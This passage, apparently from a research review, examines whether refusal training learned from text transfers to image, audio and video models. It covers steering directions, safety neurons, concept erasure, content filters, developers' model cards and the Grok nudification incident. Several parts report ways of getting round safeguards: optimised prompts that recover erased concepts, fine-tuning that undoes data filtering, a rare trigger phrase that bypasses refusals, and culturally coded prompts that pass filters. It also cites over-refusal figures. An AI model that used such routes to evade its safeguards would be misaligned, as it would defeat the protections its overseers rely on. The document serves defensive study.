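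Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2 per cent of harmless pictures and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9 per cent. With it, InternVL3.5 still refused one in ten. Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8 to 38.2 per cent, a large loss for most products. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to "modest over-refusal". They report no refusal rates for harmless videos, so the strong video results may include many needless refusals.

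Adding a picture makes some models more likely to refuse and others less likely. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. A blank picture made refusal more likely in 10 settings and less likely in 7, and had no clear effect in the other 5. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8 per cent of harmful requests as text but 29.3 per cent with the blank picture attached. Harmless photographs usually had about the same effect as the blank picture, while filler text of the same length mostly didn't. A developer who wants to reuse a text direction would therefore need to measure the effect of pictures separately for each model.

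### Shared safety neurons

In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons instead of directions. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation can be raised or lowered separately. For each of text, images and audio, they listed the 3 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most during harmful requests, then removed any that were also on the corresponding list for ordinary requests. They called the neurons that remained on all three lists universal safety neurons.

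They then switched these neurons off in two omni-models. The average attack success rate across the input types in Omni-SafetyBench rose from 29.1 to 45.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 27.7 to 46.5 per cent for VITA-1.5. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by no more than 1.3 points. Scores on a general test of text, image and audio understanding barely changed, so the rise wasn't due to a general loss of ability.

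Yu and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the neurons. One triples their activation while the model runs. The other fine-tunes only the weights connected to them, less than 0.05 per cent of the language model, on examples with text, images and audio. They then tested both methods on video, which they had not used to find or train the neurons. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model and video test | Before | Activation tripled | Neurons fine-tuned |
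|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Omni-SafetyBench | 33.4% | 16.0% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Video-SafetyBench | 30.6% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| VITA-1.5, Omni-SafetyBench | 27.8% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| VITA-1.5, Video-SafetyBench | 33.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

The Video-SafetyBench results test transfer better than the Omni-SafetyBench results, because the fine-tuning examples came from Omni-SafetyBench. Yu and colleagues tested on different requests from that benchmark, but the format was similar. However, a model that processes video as a series of frames can reuse what it learned from images, which makes transfer to video easier. Needless refusals barely increased on a set of harmless written requests, but the paper doesn't report them for harmless images, recordings or videos.

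Another problem is that some neurons may be on all three lists because they responded to a written warning, which the researchers added to the text, image and audio versions of the harmful requests when recording activity. The warning said that the request was unsafe and that the model should refuse. The researchers didn't add it to the ordinary requests, because they wanted to activate the model's defences only for the harmful ones. The experiments that switched the neurons off are better evidence, since they show that the neurons affect refusals, however the researchers found them.

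In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method and reached a different conclusion. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average during harmless requests, and kept the neuron only if refusals became clearly less likely. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they silenced the neurons they had found and repeated the search twice. Across ten vision-language models, they found an average of 88 neurons per model for harmful text and zero to nine for harmful pictures. Silencing the picture neurons had no consistent effect on new pictures.

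Silencing the text neurons, however, reduced refusals of harmful pictures with neutral questions by an average of 20 percentage points. Pictures therefore seem to trigger refusal partly through the text neurons, which fits Yu and colleagues' claim that some neurons serve several modalities. Li and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a compact mechanism that handles all modalities equally well. The rest of the mechanism for refusing harmful pictures seems to be spread over many neurons, so testing neurons one by one would mostly miss it. In some models, silencing the text neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have changed the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse.

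Li and colleagues also concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request. Zhang and colleagues dispute this because a blank picture can change refusal so much. Much of the disagreement comes from the requests they tested. Li and colleagues chose harmful requests that models already refused reliably, while Zhang and colleagues included harmless requests that sounded risky, where a slight influence can change whether the model refuses.

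### How much steering can prove

These experiments suggest that many vision-language models have a refusal signal, learned largely from text, that also works on pictures and video, but that harmful pictures don't reliably trigger it. Researchers can reuse this signal without teaching the model about harm from scratch. Studies may disagree about whether text-only training protects against image attacks partly because strengthening the signal helps only against attacks that trigger it.

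Steering is good evidence that a signal can cause refusals, but weaker evidence about why the model failed to refuse, because adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse whether or not it registered the danger. The best evidence against such blind refusals is selective steering, as in D'Incà and colleagues' comparison of harmful and harmless pictures. Even there, the direction might respond to something that usually accompanies harm, such as nudity or blood, and they counted refusals by matching stock phrases.

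Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. In two of the five models that Zhang and colleagues examined internally, the picture changed how often the model refused without changing the refusal signal they measured. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that simple steering of refusal works less well when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many current models do.

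All of these models are open and fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters in the steering and neuron experiments and about 7 billion in Xu and colleagues' tests. The largest commercial models may connect text and images more closely, but outside researchers can't check because they don't have the weights. The companies that built those models could run the same measurements and also use them to monitor a product, for example by flagging a request when the refusal signal rises but the model answers anyway. That would catch some cases where the model helps despite detecting the danger, but it would miss any danger the model doesn't detect.

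## Filters and training fixes in image, audio and video generators

When a product generates pictures, recordings or videos, the company can try to prevent harmful output at five points.

| Where the fix acts | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Captions in the training data | Text only | A harmful picture with an innocent caption |
| Pictures, recordings and videos in the training data | The material itself | Harmless items that the generator later combines |
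| The user's prompt | Usually text only | Harm that the prompt doesn't mention |
| The generator's weights | Depends on the method | Other routes to the same content |
| The finished picture, sound or clip | The output itself | Harm that depends on context |

A harmless prompt can lead to a harmful picture because a prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified. If someone asks for a woman on a beach, the generator fills in her clothes, pose and expression from patterns in its training data. Things that could be innocent alone can also be harmful together. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a syringe next to white powder, which suggests drug use. And if the user uploads a picture to edit, a request to change someone's clothes may be fine when the picture is a cartoon but degrading when it shows a real person, as in the misuse of xAI's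 Grok.

### Removing material from the training data

OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The filter removed proportionally more pictures of women than of men, so OpenAI gave more weight to some of the remaining pictures to compensate. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open generator from the same year, left out pictures that a classifier had scored as likely to be sexual. Other researchers still got explicit pictures from it later, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

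Developers now often combine several filters. *MONET* (2026) describes a dataset of 118.6 million pictures. Its makers removed 1.29 million pictures by checking against a vetted list, then another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers had flagged. They then looked through the pictures most similar to a few known sexual ones and found nothing more, which is reassuring, but this check covered only a tiny part of the collection.

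Removing every harmful picture may not be enough, because a generator can combine things it learned separately. One trained on ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults might combine the two. Child safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children would work by checking whether the filtered generator could still draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute for the real danger.

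They first compared more than 20 ways of finding the pictures to remove. In one dataset, the best method using only captions found 59 per cent of the pictures of children, the best using only the pictures themselves found 88 per cent, and a combination found 93.9 per cent. That combination also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. On a larger dataset of 34 million pictures, it missed an estimated 519,000 pictures of children.

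The researchers then trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With the generator trained on the smaller filtered dataset, 12 attempts gave a 95 per cent chance of producing a child wearing glasses, which implies that between a fifth and a quarter of single attempts succeeded. With the larger dataset, nine attempts gave the same chance. The filter had some effect, since the children looked seven to eight years older than those from the unfiltered generators. But anyone who has a generator's weights can train it further, and doing this with pictures of children undid most of the protection.

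Creţu and colleagues tested what a perfect filter would achieve by using a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses. Perfect filtering therefore seems to work against people who can only type prompts. But a new cartoon character is an easier case than children, because a generator trained on pictures of millions of adults has already learned much of what it needs to draw a child.

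Filtering can also make a model worse at harmless tasks. Generators trained on the larger filtered dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures had children in them. *Pristine Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model trained only on safe pictures doesn't learn whatever else the unsafe ones could have taught it. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse material, lists blocking dangerous combinations as an open problem and notes that some legitimate material, such as medical pictures of children, is hard to separate from what a filter should remove.

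### Learning from the pictures people choose

Users' choices can also train a generator after its initial training. The best-known public example is the 2023 dataset Pick-a-Pic. Visitors to a website typed a prompt, saw two generated pictures and picked the one they preferred. Researchers collected more than half a million of these choices and trained a reward model to predict which picture a person would pick. Other researchers used the choices to train a generator directly, with a version of Direct Preference Optimization that improves the model's ability to reconstruct the preferred picture from a noisy copy more than its ability to reconstruct the rejected one.

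A text-only fix doesn't change what an image generator learns from users' choices between pictures. Suppose someone types "portrait of a nurse" and always picks the more sexualised of two pictures. The prompt is harmless and the choice is only a click, so nothing in the example would trigger a text filter. Training on it would still make sexualised nurses more likely for everyone who types that prompt. The person choosing also wrote the prompt, and John Schulman suspects that this arrangement causes sycophancy in chatbots.

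This prediction is based on how the training works, not on measurements. A developer could test it much as Meta tested heart reactions, by training generators that differ only in how much weight the training gives to users' choices, then counting the harmful pictures each makes from harmless prompts.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Retraining a large generator without the unwanted pictures is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to make an existing one forget. Most image generators start with random noise and remove a little at a time. At each step, the network predicts the noise both with and without the prompt, and the difference between the two predictions steers the picture towards what the user asked for. Concept erasure changes the weights so that a particular word no longer steers the picture that way. One widely used method, ESD, trains the network towards this target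 whenever the word appears:

target = prediction without the word − η × (prediction with the word − prediction without it)

Suppose that, at one point in the picture, the original network predicts 0.20 without the word and 0.50 with it. If η is 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so the word now steers the picture away from the concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describes two other groups of methods. One weakens the attention links through which words affect the picture, and the other directly calculates an edit to those links.

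*M-ErasureBench* (2025) measured how often an erased concept came back, using both ordinary prompts and prompts optimised to bring it back.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE, a direct edit | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler, trained against such prompts | 15.0% | 14.8% |

All three methods help, but even with the best one, the concept still appears in about one picture in seven. Receler's steady result is encouraging, although a method trained against one kind of attack may do worse against another. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that generators still produced nudity in response to harmless prompts after ESD was used to erase it.

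ESD changes the network that draws the picture but identifies the concept by its name, so the visual knowledge may survive and other words may still lead to it. *Erased but Recoverable* also considers whether a concept stays erased when someone fine-tunes the generator for another purpose, a question it says earlier research had largely neglected. A company that erases a concept and then trains on its users' choices would need to check after each update that the concept is still erased.

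### Borrowing a safety direction from a language model

Adding a direction to a language model's hidden states can make it refuse harmful requests. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, tested whether a direction taken from a language model could also make an image generator safer, without using any harmful material on the generator's side. Their method relies on the text encoder, the part of a generator that turns the prompt into lists of numbers for the drawing network. It has four steps:

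1. Give a language model, such as Llama 3.1, 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe almost the same scene, one safe and one unsafe. For example, one prompt has a man lying still on a city pavement and the other has a bloodied corpse there. Subtract the unsafe prompt's hidden state from the safe one's, and average the differences to get a direction that points towards safety.
2. Give 27,000 ordinary texts to both the language model and the generator's text encoder, and fit a formula that converts one set of hidden states into the other.
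3. Use the formula to convert the safety direction, then rescale it. If ordinary texts typically have hidden states of length 10 in the language model and 30 in the encoder, a direction of length 2 becomes one of length 6.
4. Multiply the result by a chosen strength, α, and add it to the encoder's output for every token of the user's prompt.

The researchers tried several formulas. The simplest can only rotate the hidden states, while another, based on regression, can also stretch them. They tested four generators on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and counted a picture as unsafe if either of two image classifiers flagged it. The table shows the percentage of unsafe pictures with Llama as the source, with FID scores in brackets. FID measures how much a set of pictures made from harmless captions differs from a reference set. Lower scores are better.

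| Generator | Unmodified | Random direction | Llama's direction, rotated | Llama's direction, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7 (29.2) | 28.1 (31.8) | 3.8 (34.4) | 11.0 (35.5) |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6 (34.5) | 29.9 (36.6) | 3.5 (49.1) | 12.4 (42.4) |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 (31.5) | 22.2 (42.1) | 8.7 (43.1) | 17.1 (33.9) |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 (31.7) | 17.1 (45.8) | 0.2 (73.5) | 10.5 (42.2) |

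The direction from Llama greatly reduced unsafe pictures in all four generators. With regression, it did nearly as well as a direction calculated from harmful prompts in the generator's own encoder, which left 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of pictures unsafe. Directions from two other language models gave broadly similar results.

Every FID score for Llama's direction is worse than the unmodified generator's, although the paper's abstract says the gains don't reduce quality. The near-perfect safety result for Z-Image-Turbo came with an FID more than twice as high. Some of the improvement may also come from damage to the generators, since a random direction cut unsafe pictures by more than 40 per cent in both Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. The regression result for Qwen-Image is more convincing than the rotated one because it beat the random direction on safety and did much less harm to quality.

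The direction is also transferred only from one system that reads text to another, and the drawing network's weights don't change. It can weaken the effect of "bloodied corpse" in a prompt, but it would probably have less effect on harmful content that the drawing network adds by itself or that comes from a photograph the user uploads.

### Filtering prompts and finished pictures

Most filters on prompts and outputs look for known signs of harm. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) compared two prompt filters, a keyword list and a classifier, with two image classifiers, and found that the prompt filters did better. One of the image classifiers was good at detecting pornography but weaker on other kinds of harm. The keyword list had an advantage, though, because the researchers had built it for this benchmark.

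Prompts without obvious warning signs are much harder to filter. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 descriptions of scenes that look ordinary to most people but contain something with a harmful meaning in one part of the world, such as an insulting gesture or a far-right code. In a test of five image generation systems with their built-in filters, 96.3 per cent of a sample of these descriptions got past both the prompt filter and the image filter.

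That number alone doesn't show whether the filters miss cultural meanings in particular or are weak in general. A separate moderation system did better. It blocked 78 per cent of the prompts about privacy, which often still contained telltale words, but only 37 per cent of those about religion, where the harm came from a symbol.

The study has better evidence that cultural knowledge matters. A language model rated how harmful each described scene was from 0 to 10. Background on the relevant region raised its average rating for the culture-specific scenes from 6.92 to 7.74, but hardly changed its ratings of the openly harmful scenes. Background on the wrong region didn't help. The average for East Asian scenes was 7.45 with no background, 7.67 with East Asian background and 7.16 with European background. These gaps may understate the problem because the model, unlike an ordinary filter, was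 always told which type of harm to look for.

Zhang and colleagues tested generators on 51 pairs of things that are harmless alone but harmful together, such as a syringe and powder. To separate safety from drawing ability, they also calculated how often a generator avoided the harmful meaning when it drew both things.

| Generator | Drew both things | Avoided harm, all prompts | Avoided harm when it drew both |
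|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 16.0% | 4.2% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks by far the safest in the middle column, but mainly because it often failed to draw what the prompt described. Better generators are therefore likely to look less safe on tests like this, even with the same safeguards. FLUX.1's result is somewhat inflated because the researchers used it to select the prompts, discarding those it drew badly. GPT-image-2, a commercial generator from OpenAI, answered a smaller set of 510 prompts.

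Existing image filters missed many of these combinations. A detector trained on some of the pairs got better at catching those, but did worse on pairs it hadn't seen. Concept erasure gave only limited protection and could damage the generator's ability to draw each harmless thing on its own.

However, not everyone would call all of these pictures harmful. Zhang and colleagues count a child in an arcade as a sign of underage gambling, and a filter that blocked such pictures would also block many birthday photos. A company that wants to filter out harmful combinations has to decide how many harmless ones it is willing to block.

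### Refusing in words and drawing anyway

Some models generate both text and images, so the two kinds of output can be compared within one system. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with harmful requests for text and for images, and used three other models to judge the results. The table shows the percentage of outputs judged harmful.

| Model | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
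| GPT-5 | 6.2 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.4 | 44.0 |
| Show-o | 15.5 | 60.6 |
| Janus-Pro | 50.3 | 64.1 |
| BAGEL | 54.5 | 66.8 |
| Nexus-GEN | 43.1 | 42.6 |

Most of the models did worse with pictures, and GPT-5 did worse still when it had to combine several uploaded pictures (34.8 per cent). But the text and picture requests covered different subjects, so the gaps don't measure transfer precisely. Gemini's text and picture results also came from different models.

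When GPT-5 refused to write something, it usually did so in its own words. For images, both GPT-5 and Gemini refused only through the surrounding system, which blocked the request and returned an error or nothing at all. GPT-5's image output therefore seems to have been protected mainly by a separate filter, with little contribution from the refusals the model had learned in text.

Many open models have no such filter and no way to refuse. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* that Janus-Pro refused 39.8 per cent of harmful requests for text but none of the requests for unsafe pictures. Emu3, JanusFlow and Tar-1.5B also refused none of the picture requests. These models generate pictures in a separate mode that goes straight from the prompt to the picture, so training them to write "I can't help with that" has no effect once the user has chosen that mode.

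Janus-Pro refused none of the requests for pictures, but 66 per cent of its pictures were safe by the researchers' broadest measure, which checks each output both alone and against the request. The figure for its text was slightly lower, at 64 per cent. Some of the pictures were presumably safe because the model couldn't draw what the user wanted.

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, tested a text-only fix more directly, using pictures of feet as a stand-in for harmful content. They trained Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to a rare phrase, then trained it in text to refuse requests for feet. The model then refused 89 per cent of requests that used ordinary words but only 24 per cent of those with the rare phrase. It could still draw feet well in the mode that goes straight to a picture. These figures are averages of three training runs, and the refusal rates varied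 a lot between runs.

The rare phrase is weaker evidence about modalities than it appears, because refusal training never covered it and a text-only model might have missed it too. Other experiments in the same paper support the idea that a model can learn to draw something without being able to describe it. The researchers trained two models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately, but their answers to questions about hair or eye colour were little better than chance. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, showed a similar gap with famous film posters. Its written descriptions failed 45 per cent of the items on a checklist, while the posters it drew failed 6 per cent. A safety check based on a model's own written description won't be reliable if the model can't describe what it is about to draw.

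Training a language model to generate images may also weaken its refusals in text. Bagel and Tar-7B both start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Peng and colleagues found that the original model gave unsafe answers to 1.9 per cent of their harmful written requests, compared with 25.7 per cent for Tar-7B and 46.3 per cent for Bagel. They also found that the probability of the first word beginning a refusal was 94 per cent for the original model, 17 per cent for Tar-7B and about 0.002 per cent for Bagel.

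This is a large loss, and it occurred on requests that didn't involve pictures. It doesn't prove that training on pictures caused the loss, because the comparison doesn't include a copy of Qwen trained for as long on harmless text. Whatever the cause, a developer who adds image generation to a safe language model can't assume that it will still refuse the requests it refused before.

### Video and speech

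Video generators usually read prompts through a text encoder, as image generators do, so some of the same fixes apply. Poppi and colleagues added their safety direction to Wan2.2, an open video generator, and tested it on 286 prompts. At the strongest setting, about 7 per cent of the videos were unsafe, compared with about 75 per cent when they steered the generator in the unsafe direction. The improvement over the unmodified generator is smaller. They checked only four still frames from each video, using image classifiers, which could easily miss a threatening gesture that takes two seconds to complete.

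There is much less evidence about speech generators. Filtering the words can't stop a generator from imitating a real person's voice. A harmless sentence such as "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone" can start a fraud when spoken in a stolen voice. To prevent that, a company has to restrict which voices the generator can use, or compare the finished recording with the voices it has approved.

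## Developers' evaluations and incidents in released products

Developers publish some of their safety tests in documents called system cards or model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is an early example that directly compares text and speech. GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single network, so refusals it learned from written requests could carry over to spoken ones through the same weights.

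### The same requests, typed and spoken

OpenAI turned the prompts from its existing written safety tests into recordings with Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser. It gave the recordings to GPT-4o, transcribed the spoken replies, and checked the transcripts with the classifier it normally used for written replies.

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that were not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Harmless requests that the model did not refuse | 0.81 | 0.82 |

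At these rates, 1,000 harmful requests would produce about 50 unsafe replies if typed and 70 if spoken. OpenAI concluded that its safety training for text had carried over to speech. The table doesn't include margins of error or the number of prompts. If there were 1,000 prompts in each form, the margin of error on the gap in unsafe replies would be about 2 percentage points, as large as the gap. The result also fits Omni-SafetyBench, where speaking a whole request made little difference for most models.

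This result is weaker evidence about text-only fixes, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on audio after pretraining and didn't report scores for a copy without that training. A filter may also have raised the score. OpenAI runs a moderation model on transcripts of both sides of a spoken conversation and blocks harmful replies. A footnote to the over-refusal scores mentions conversations that the system disconnects unnecessarily, which suggests that some blocking was active during the test. If so, the 0.93 score reflects the model and filter together, and the model alone might have scored lower.

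The recordings were also cleaner than most real speech. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over one another. Its testers saw "anecdotal evidence" that the model became less safe when recordings were noisy or echoing, or when someone interrupted it, but the card includes no figures. OpenAI also tested 27 English voice samples from people in many countries and found no variation in refusals between speakers.

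### Risks that exist only in speech

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice in its replies. OpenAI trained the model on examples in approved voices and added a classifier that checks the output as the model generates it and stops the conversation if the voice is wrong. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4 per cent of its alarms in English and 5 per cent in other languages were false.

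OpenAI states that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model". A classifier makes the product safer by ending the conversation when this happens, but the weights can still produce the imitation.

Other problems needed training on voices specifically. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify people by their voices 83 per cent of the time, and the released version 98 per cent. Its compliance with acceptable requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, rose from 70 to 83 per cent. When asked about a speaker's traits, the model was supposed to refuse to guess their intelligence but answer cautiously about their accent. It handled 60 per cent of these questions correctly at first and 84 per cent at release.

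OpenAI decided to restrict erotic and violent content more in speech than in text because hearing it may affect people more than reading it, so a model that behaved identically in both modalities would have broken this rule.

The over-refusal score also misses some refusals of audio tasks. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, an outside evaluation from 2025, found that GPT-4o got almost nothing right on some audio tasks that other models handled well. It traced this to stock refusals, such as an apology for being unable to classify the genre of a piece of music. OpenAI's test couldn't have revealed these refusals because it consisted of written prompts read aloud, which can't include music. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the model had learned to refuse or a classifier had blocked the answer.

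### Google's separate scores for text and images

Google DeepMind reports how often each new Gemini model breaks the company's safety policies compared with an earlier model, with separate results for written prompts and for prompts with images. The model answers in text in both cases. The table below uses eight of its model cards: *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The figures are changes in percentage points, and negative numbers are improvements in every column.

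| New model | Compared with | Text | Images | Other languages | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +3.1 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.33 | +0.11 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, March 2026 | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −21.7 | −1.84 | −14.41 |
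| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | 0 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | 0 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | 0 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | 0.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

Text and image safety moved in opposite directions in two Gemini releases. Gemini 3 Pro broke the rules less often than its predecessor with written prompts but more often with images. Google DeepMind still summarised the model as safer overall. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, text safety worsened and image safety improved, but the changes were small enough to be noise.

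In these results, text scores predict image scores poorly. The results don't show that a text-only fix failed to carry over, because Google changed many other things between versions and doesn't say which changes used only text. The two tests may also cover different requests.

The four zeros in a row might mean that Google's work on text did nothing for images, or that the models already passed almost every image test and had no room to improve, however well the fixes carried over. Google publishes only the changes, so a reader can't tell whether a model stayed at 1 per cent or at 20.

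If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's failure rate on the safety test with images was 21.7 points lower than the older model's, the older model must have failed at least 21.7 per cent of that test, since a rate can't be below zero. The older model's failure rate in ordinary use was presumably much lower, because safety tests concentrate on difficult requests. The newer model also refused far fewer prompts that it should have answered, so it didn't become safer simply by refusing more.

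Automated grading makes the results somewhat less certain. Google has people review the flagged replies, and it reports that the declines came overwhelmingly from false alarms or minor violations. This makes the 3.1-point decline in Gemini 3 Pro less worrying. But if false alarms are common, they could also account for part of an improvement, and in the cards Google describes no similar check on the improvements.

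Google DeepMind warns against comparing results across model cards because it keeps revising the prompts and the grading. That warning applies to the improvement of about 4.5 points obtained by adding up the text column from Gemini 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash. The revisions can make each test better while leaving outsiders unable to follow progress over a year.

All of these scores concern text and images, although Gemini 3.8 Flash also accepts audio and video. Google may test audio without reporting a score here, since the cards present only some of its internal tests and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists separate cards for its speech products. But readers of the main card can't compare results for typed and spoken requests, as they could with OpenAI's 2024 card.

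Gemini 3.8 Flash's 5.4-point decline in other languages is larger than any recent change in the text or image scores. A translated request is still text, so a model can get safer for one form of request and less safe for another even within one modality.

### Testing a product with its filters on

The coverage is thinner still for models that generate pictures or video.

| Model and card | Accepts | Produces | Safety scores given by modality |
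|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio | Text and speech |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | Text | Text and images |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound | None |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes human and automated attempts to make the video generator misbehave, but gives no results. The model's protections include filters in the released product and SynthID, a watermark that identifies AI-generated material. The model can change what a person in a video appears to be saying, but Google restricted that feature while it worked out how to offer it safely.

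OpenAI (2025) tested the image generator in GPT-4o with prompts from outside experts, automated attacks and real-world scenarios. It tested the whole "safety stack", meaning the model together with the safeguards around it. This is the right way to find out what ChatGPT will draw for a customer, but two products with the same result can differ in how much they depend on their filters. Suppose one generator would draw 30 of 100 harmful requests and its filters stop 28 of them, while another would draw only two and has no filters. Both products fail twice in 100 attempts, but the first would fail 30 times if its filters stopped working or someone found a way around them.

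Developers could publish safety results both with and without inference-time safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already discusses training and "inference-time safeguards" under separate headings. Running the same requests in text, images and speech, with those safeguards on and off, would show how much training and safeguards each contribute, and whether the training carried over between modalities or the filters accounted for the safe results.

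### The Grok image incident

In December 2025 and January 2026, people used the image-editing feature of xAI's Grok to make nude pictures of real people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes global outrage over the pictures and presents the later EU ban as a response to that outrage.

A few months earlier, in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI had rated the model's overall risk of malicious use as low. xAI had tested whether the model would help with serious crimes, including creating or distributing child sexual abuse material, and reported that its safeguards removed most of the risk. A chatbot may use a different model to edit pictures, so the incident doesn't prove those results wrong. But testing whether a model will assist with a crime provides little evidence of what happens when someone uploads a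 photograph of a colleague and asks for different clothes. Developers decide which failures to look for, and OpenAI had similarly released its flattering GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy.

The pictures show that the generator's weights could produce this material, but not why nothing stopped it. A filter might have classified the wording of the request as harmless, or failed to detect that the finished picture showed a real person. The company's rules might also have allowed such edits, in which case the filters could have been working as intended. These explanations call for different remedies, and the pictures alone aren't enough to establish which is correct.

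Comparing interfaces would help show where a refusal comes from. If the same model refuses an edit on a website but performs it in an app, the difference probably comes from the filters or rules around the model, because the weights are the same. A restriction on one interface doesn't protect people if another still offers the feature. Limiting who can use image editing reduces the number of harmful pictures but doesn't make the model less able to create them.

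Counting the pictures measures the harm but not how often Grok's safeguards failed. Suppose researchers find 10,000 non-consensual nudes. If users made 1 million edits over the same period, the pictures are 1 per cent of the total, and if they made 100 million, 0.01 per cent. Neither figure is an attack success rate, which would require the number of harmful requests, including those Grok refused, and probably only the company has that number. A low percentage would be a weak defence in any case, because the people in the 10,000 pictures suffer the same harm whatever the rate.

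### The EU ban on nudification

An EU ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, before the Grok incident, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Negotiators reached a political agreement in May 2026, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, credited Parliament with fighting for the ban.

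*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions. They cover realistic AI-generated images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies to selling or supplying a system that generates such material and to using a system to generate it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

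The agreed text of the EU ban covers apps that advertise nudification and also systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general image editor could therefore break the law even if its makers never intended it to produce nudes. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

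A company could presumably meet that requirement with filters, without changing the weights. For image editing, the filters would have to check the uploaded picture as well as the text, and they still couldn't determine whether the person pictured had agreed. A cautious company might refuse all such edits of real people, even when users upload pictures of themselves.

The wording may also leave a gap, because "intimate parts", read literally, might not cover an edit that puts a stranger in a bikini, no matter how humiliating she finds it.

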